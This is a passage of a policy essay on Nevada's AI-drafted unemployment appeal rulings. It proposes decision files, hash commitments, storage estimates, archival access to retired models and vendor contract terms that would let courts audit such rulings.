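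But in March 2026 The Nevada Independent reported that accuracy problems had delayed the launch and that the department planned to start using the tool "in the coming weeks". A later opinion column in the same outlet, *Wrong answers, faster*, says the department has rolled it out, but gives no date or source. None of these accounts identifies a live appeal that the tool helped decide. The March report is the most detailed, so the tool was probably close to launch that spring. Whether referees now use it is unconfirmed.

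The expected time savings have also shrunk. In 2024 Stanfield told The Nevada Independent that a ruling took three hours on average and that the tool could produce one within five minutes. By March 2026 the department expected human review to add 10 to 30 minutes. A three-hour ruling would still take far less time, but a simple one that used to take ten minutes could take longer.

Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, told Gizmodo that the department would save the time it hoped for only if the review was "very cursory". Bryan Driscoll, the consultant who wrote the opinion column, warns of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's recommendation. He thinks a referee who keeps rejecting drafts will look like a bottleneck. These are predictions, because nobody has published measurements of how Nevada's referees behave. Referees have an advantage over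 Joan Pruitt's caseworker, because they conducted the hearing and can remember what the witnesses said.

An error that a referee misses may be hard to correct. Elizabeth Carmona, a lawyer at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that a district court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's on questions of fact. Nevada's unemployment statute makes findings of fact conclusive only if evidence supports them, so a claimant could still challenge a fact that the model invented. A transcription error would be harder to challenge, because the transcript would appear to support the false finding.

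### A file for one appeal

A hypothetical case shows what the department would need to save. Dana Reyes, a hotel housekeeper in Reno, loses her job after missing a shift. At her hearing, she says of her supervisor, "I did call him", but the software transcribes this as "I didn't call him". The tool drafts a ruling that Reyes missed work without notice and is disqualified for misconduct. The referee, who has held many hearings since hers, changes one sentence and signs the ruling.

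Comparing Pruitt's letter with her medical file exposed the error. But Reyes's ruling matches the transcript, so her lawyer needs the recording to check the transcript. The decision file should therefore cover everything from the hearing to the signature.

| What to save | Contents in Reyes's case | Question on appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Recording and transcript | The audio, the original transcript and any corrections | Did Reyes say what the ruling claims? |
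| Snapshot identifier | The exact model name and the service that ran it | Which model wrote the draft, and had the department tested it? |
| System prompt version | The full standing instructions in force that day, with a version number | Did the instructions misstate the law or favor one result? |
| Full prompt | Every word the program sent, with a list of any exhibits it left out | Did the model receive all of the evidence? |
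| Retrieved passages | The text of each law and past appeal, with its source and date | Did the draft rely on law that was current and relevant? |
| Settings | Temperature, length limit and, if available, the seed | Can an expert repeat the request under the same conditions? |
| Raw output | The unedited draft | Which findings came from the model? |
| Referee's edits and reasons | Each change, and a short note of the referee's own reasons | Did the referee decide the appeal, and on what ground? |
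| Timestamps | When the draft arrived, and when the referee opened it, opened the exhibits and signed | Did the referee form a view before reading the draft? |

The department must save the prompt as the model received it. Nevada's 2024 policy on AI bars agencies from using personal data without anonymizing it. If software replaces the names in Reyes's transcript and gives her supervisor and a coworker the same label, the model may confuse them. The department would see the labeling mistake only in the altered text.

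The record should include the full text of the retrieved passages as well as links, because the department may update the database after the ruling. A reader can then trace an error to its source. If the program retrieved a repealed rule, the department needs to correct the database. If it retrieved the right rule and the draft misapplied it, the problem lies with the model or its instructions. Gizmodo cites a study by researchers at Yale and Stanford in which commercial legal research tools of this type gave incorrect or misleading answers 17 to 33 percent of the time.

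The referee's own reasons may be the most valuable part of the file, but only if she writes them before opening the model's draft. Two or three sentences written right after the hearing would be enough: "The claimant says she phoned her supervisor the night before. He denies it. I believe her." If the draft contradicted this note, the program could block the ruling until the referee resolved the difference. A note written after she read the draft would be weaker evidence, since she might have adopted the model's reasoning.

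Timestamps can be ambiguous. A referee who signs a draft four minutes after opening it may have read it carelessly, or may remember a simple hearing well. An earlier note would make the short time less troubling.

Matthew Dahl, who co-wrote the study of legal research tools, told Gizmodo that it is hard to take a "snapshot" of a model's decision-making for later questioning. The decision file instead preserves what the program sent to the model, what the model returned and what the referee did next. That is enough to find the error in Reyes's case without knowing how the model works.

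### Showing that nobody changed the file

A hash can help Reyes's lawyer check whether someone edited the file after Reyes sued. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the hash of "hello" starts with 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" starts with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

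When the draft arrives, the program should calculate a hash of everything in the file and send it to someone the department doesn't control, such as a court clerk or the state archives. It should send another when the referee signs. The recipient stores each hash with the time it arrived, but never sees the file. If an official later adds to the referee's note that Reyes was evasive, the file will no longer match the stored hash.

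A plain hash can reveal a short entry. If the department hashed only the word "deny" or "approve", anyone could hash both words and see which one matched. A cryptographic commitment prevents this by adding a long random number:

c = H(r, m)

Here m is the material, r is the random number, H is the hash function and c is the commitment. The department gives c to the outside body and keeps r and m secret. On appeal it reveals both, and Reyes's expert recalculates c. The department cannot substitute different material, because it would need to find another r and m that produce the same c.

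*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) proposes a more ambitious use of commitments. An agency would commit to its decision rule before applying it, then use cryptographic proofs to show that it had applied the same rule to everyone, even if the rule stayed secret. That would suit a program with fixed formulas, like Houston's teacher scores. Nevada could commit to its system prompt, database and settings, but only Google could commit to the model's weights. Proofs for large models are also still far too slow for routine use.

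The department could deposit one hash for each day's appeals instead of one for every appeal. To produce it, the program can hash the day's hashes together in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, until only one remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. For a tree of 10,000 files, the department could prove that Reyes's file was included by supplying 14 other hashes, which take up less than 500 bytes in total. If the files are also numbered consecutively, a gap would show that one is missing.

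A hash can't restore a deleted file or reveal a change made before the outside body received the hash. It also can't show that the file's contents are true, so Reyes's mistaken transcript would still match its hash.

### Storage for 10,000 files and one model

Driscoll writes that Nevada had more than 10,000 outstanding appeals in summer 2024, so 10,000 files is a realistic number. The estimate below assumes a one-hour hearing and 100 pages of exhibits for each appeal.

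| Material | Assumption | One appeal | 10,000 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 150 words a minute, 6 characters a word | 0.05 MB | 0.5 GB |
| Text of exhibits | 3,000 characters a page | 0.3 MB | 3 GB |
| Retrieved passages, instructions, drafts and notes | 50 pages of text | 0.15 MB | 1.5 GB |
| Scanned exhibits | 100 KB a page | 10 MB | 100 GB |
| Audio recording | 64 kilobits a second | 29 MB | 290 GB |
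| Total | | About 40 MB | About 395 GB |

The text alone takes 5 gigabytes, and everything would fit on an ordinary laptop drive. Storage would cost about $95 a year, assuming a price of two cents per gigabyte per month. The extra cost could be smaller because much of this material should already be in the department's case system.

The size of a model's weights depends on how many there are and how precisely the vendor stores them, and Google publishes neither figure for its main Gemini models. A model with one trillion weights at two bytes each would take 2,000 gigabytes, 400 times as much as the text of all 10,000 files. At the same price, storing it would cost about $480 a year, and one copy would serve every ruling drafted with that snapshot.

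Running the model costs more. Holding the weights alone would take at least 25 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, a common size in data centers. Renting 25 of them at an assumed $3 an hour each would cost $600 for an eight-hour day of tests, which is probably less than an expert witness would cost. The main obstacle to a test is that the vendor controls the weights.

### Four forms of archival access

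A decision file is enough to correct Reyes's ruling, but not to determine whether the model treats housekeepers worse than office workers. Testing that requires experiments on the original snapshot, and once the model is retired, those experiments depend on what the department arranged beforehand.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | What a court can obtain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
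| Vendor-run access under court supervision | The vendor | Answers to requests that the judge has approved | The vendor may refuse, close down or delete the weights |
| Escrow | An independent agent | Tests on a sealed copy after an agreed event, such as retirement | Vendors may not agree, and the copy may not run |
| Open-weight model | The agency | As many tests as either side's expert needs | The agency must run, secure and maintain the model |
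| None | The vendor or nobody | The decision file and earlier test results | No new experiment is possible |

Under vendor-run access, the parties would agree on the requests and the number of runs, and a neutral expert would watch the vendor run them. The weights would never leave the vendor's computers. The expert would need to confirm that the vendor was running the right model, and could do so by checking the stored copy against a hash of the weights if the vendor had deposited one when it released the model. Some vendors already keep the weights of retired models, so this arrangement would require less of them than the alternatives.

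Escrow is familiar from software contracts, in which a customer may receive the source code if the supplier goes bankrupt. It seems unrealistic at present for a leading commercial model, because the weights are among the vendor's most valuable secrets and each extra copy could be stolen. The escrow agent would also need the software that runs the model, access to suitable processors and regular tests to confirm that the copy works.

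An open-weight model gives the agency the most control, and with the right software it can produce the same text again from the same input. But the agency has to do work that a hosted service would handle, and even the best open model may draft worse rulings. Claimants would be worse off if the agency accepted more mistakes to make them easier to study.

For Nevada's appeals, vendor-run access to the retired model looks like the best compromise. Most claimants would never need it, because they could find most errors using the written ruling, the recording and the decision file. An agency that relies on a score alone has a much stronger reason to keep its own copy of the model.

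### What an agency can demand from a vendor

Federal agencies buy AI under memo M-25-22, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. Under the memo, agencies are to avoid depending on a single vendor, partly through contract terms on moving data and models elsewhere, and to set terms for monitoring system performance. Vendors may not use an agency's non-public data to train publicly available models without the agency's consent. These provisions give an agency a basis for demanding logs and test access, but they do not entitle it to a commercial model's weights or require a vendor to keep a retired model available.

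The General Services Administration, through which many agencies buy software, proposed its own standard AI clause in March 2026. A proposed clause does not bind a vendor, so an agency has to check what its own contract contains. The memo and the clause both concern federal contracts, so neither governs Nevada's purchase.

Press reports on Nevada's contract describe terms on accuracy, privacy and security, but no promise about retired models. The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* points out that commercial licenses often shield a model's architecture and training data from the agency that uses it. For an appeal, the agency can manage without either. It would do better to negotiate for

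- the exact snapshot name with every answer, and no change of model without its approval,
- automatic copies of prompts, retrieved passages and outputs in storage that it controls,
- at least six months' notice of retirement, with the old model still available for tests,
- supervised testing for as long as an appeal could last, even after the contract ends, and
- permission to give a court the results and the relevant records.

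A vendor is more likely to accept the first three than the last two, which could involve it in other people's lawsuits. A small agency may have to take the vendor's standard terms. Several states buying together would have more bargaining power.

### Reviewing the system as well as the ruling

A decision file covers a single case. Nicholas Caputo, a law professor at Johns Hopkins University, wants courts to have a record of the whole system too. His paper *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes extending the administrative record to AI with a "Model and System Dossier", which would document the purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions of each AI system an agency uses in an official action. Many systems might need a dossier, since federal agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact".

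Nevada's dossier would include the tests on old appeals, the incorrect citations and missed documents, and the date each fault was fixed. Reyes's decision file would list the versions of the model and program used to draft her decision. Her lawyer could then check whether the department had fixed a known fault before or after her hearing.

Caputo also proposes a "material-model-change trigger", which would specify when updating a system amounts to amending the rule it applies. In those cases, the agency would have to follow a legal procedure for the change. This is urgent for hosted models, because an agency may have to replace a retired model it would rather keep.

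Nevada could look for such a change by running both models on the same 500 old appeals before the older one retires. Suppose they recommend different results in 60 cases. If the new model favors the claimant in 30 of those and the employer in the other 30, much of the difference may be random variation. If it favors the employer in 55 and the claimant in five, it is effectively applying a stricter standard, although nobody has changed the law. The total is 60 either way, so Nevada would also need to count how many disagreements favor each side. How uneven the split must be to count as a change in standard is a legal choice.

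Caputo's remaining proposal, "deference to audit", would have courts check whether an agency had audited its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. An agency could use the same audit in many cases, so the work of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of decisions. The audit would also remain available after the model is retired. But a system can pass an audit and still get a particular person's case wrong. The Regulatory Review describes an Arkansas program that cut an amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems". An audit might count that as one error among thousands, while anyone reading the patient's file would see it at once. Courts should therefore treat a good audit as evidence about the system, but still review the individual case.

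In *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, Orbea and Froude suggest three factors for deciding how closely courts should scrutinize regulations developed with AI: how much discretion Congress gave the agency, where and how the agency used AI, and whether the subject affects people's rights or safety. Courts would be less concerned about AI that retrieves facts or summarizes documents for experts than about AI that drafts the substance of a policy.

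By analogy, two of the factors favor close scrutiny in Nevada, because the tool drafts the ruling and the ruling determines whether someone receives benefits. The discretion factor is less clear, because unemployment law is fairly detailed but a referee must still judge whether conduct amounts to misconduct.

The distinction between summarizing and drafting is useful but not enough. If the referee relies on a summary instead of the recording, and the summary omits Reyes's phone call, it could determine the result as surely as a drafted ruling. Courts should also ask whether the official checked the underlying evidence.

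*Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, by Ascher and Lewis, describes minimum duties for an agency that relies on a language model to write regulations. The agency should explain how it chose, developed and prompted the model, how it checked the results, and why it considers them reliable. Courts have long expected similar explanations of mathematical models. The paper does not offer a sliding scale of duties based on the AI's role, and it leaves less extensive uses "for another day".

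They mainly criticize rubber-stamping, and they cite a federal proposal that allowed 12 minutes for a person to review an AI-generated plan to repeal regulations. Nevada's 10 to 30 minutes are different because the referee is reviewing a single case that she has already heard. Whether she checked the evidence matters more than how long she took, and a decision file would help show whether she did.

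All these proposals come from legal scholars and advocates, and mainly concern federal law. Nevada's courts can adopt their reasoning but are not required to. An agency that prepares a dossier anyway will find it easier to defend its rulings after the model is retired.

### Cost, privacy and hidden use

Staff time costs more than storage. If each referee's note takes three minutes, 10,000 appeals require 500 hours of writing. If 5 percent of the rulings go to court and each file takes an hour to prepare for disclosure, that adds another 500 hours. The total is six minutes per appeal, which would use up part of the promised time savings. The notes should save some of that time by helping referees catch mistakes before a claimant has to appeal. If the tool saves time only when referees skip this work, the savings harm claimants.

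Privacy is a more serious objection. Appeal records can contain Social Security numbers, tax information and details of a person's health and family. A second copy of everything would give a thief another target. The department can reduce the risk by storing each exhibit once, in its existing case system, and putting only the exhibit's hash and location in the decision file. It must then prevent anyone from deleting or replacing the exhibit. It must also keep its old encryption keys, because files encrypted with a lost key can't be read.

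Because the database includes past appeals, the retrieved passages in the prompt for Reyes's ruling may contain details about other claimants. The department should save the exact text but remove those details from the copy it gives her. If a removed detail might have influenced the ruling, the judge could inspect the full version privately.

Staff may also avoid the official tool because it records what they do. A referee who dislikes having her notes saved could paste a transcript into a personal chatbot and copy the answer back. Reyes's file would then look complete but omit the chatbot exchange. A draft bill in Wyoming would require agencies to record which employees use automated systems, according to Wyoming Public Media's *Lawmakers debate how to regulate government use of AI* (2026). An investigator could use that list to decide whom to question, but it would not show what anyone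 had typed, and it would miss employees who used their own accounts.

Logging can't eliminate hidden AI use, but an agency can make it less tempting by providing an approved tool that works well, blocking other chatbots on its computers and asking referees to confirm in each file that they used no other AI. The agency should also promise not to use the logs to penalize referees who work slowly or reject many drafts. Otherwise, the logs would pressure referees to agree with the model, a problem Driscoll warns about.

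Claimants need to know that the file exists. Nevada does not require their consent before it uses the tool, and Driscoll writes that it is unclear whether the department will tell them it was used. The department could add a sentence to each ruling disclosing that AI helped draft it and explaining how to request the file. Without that notice, Reyes would have no reason to ask for the recording, and a mistake could go undetected even if the department had a complete record of it.
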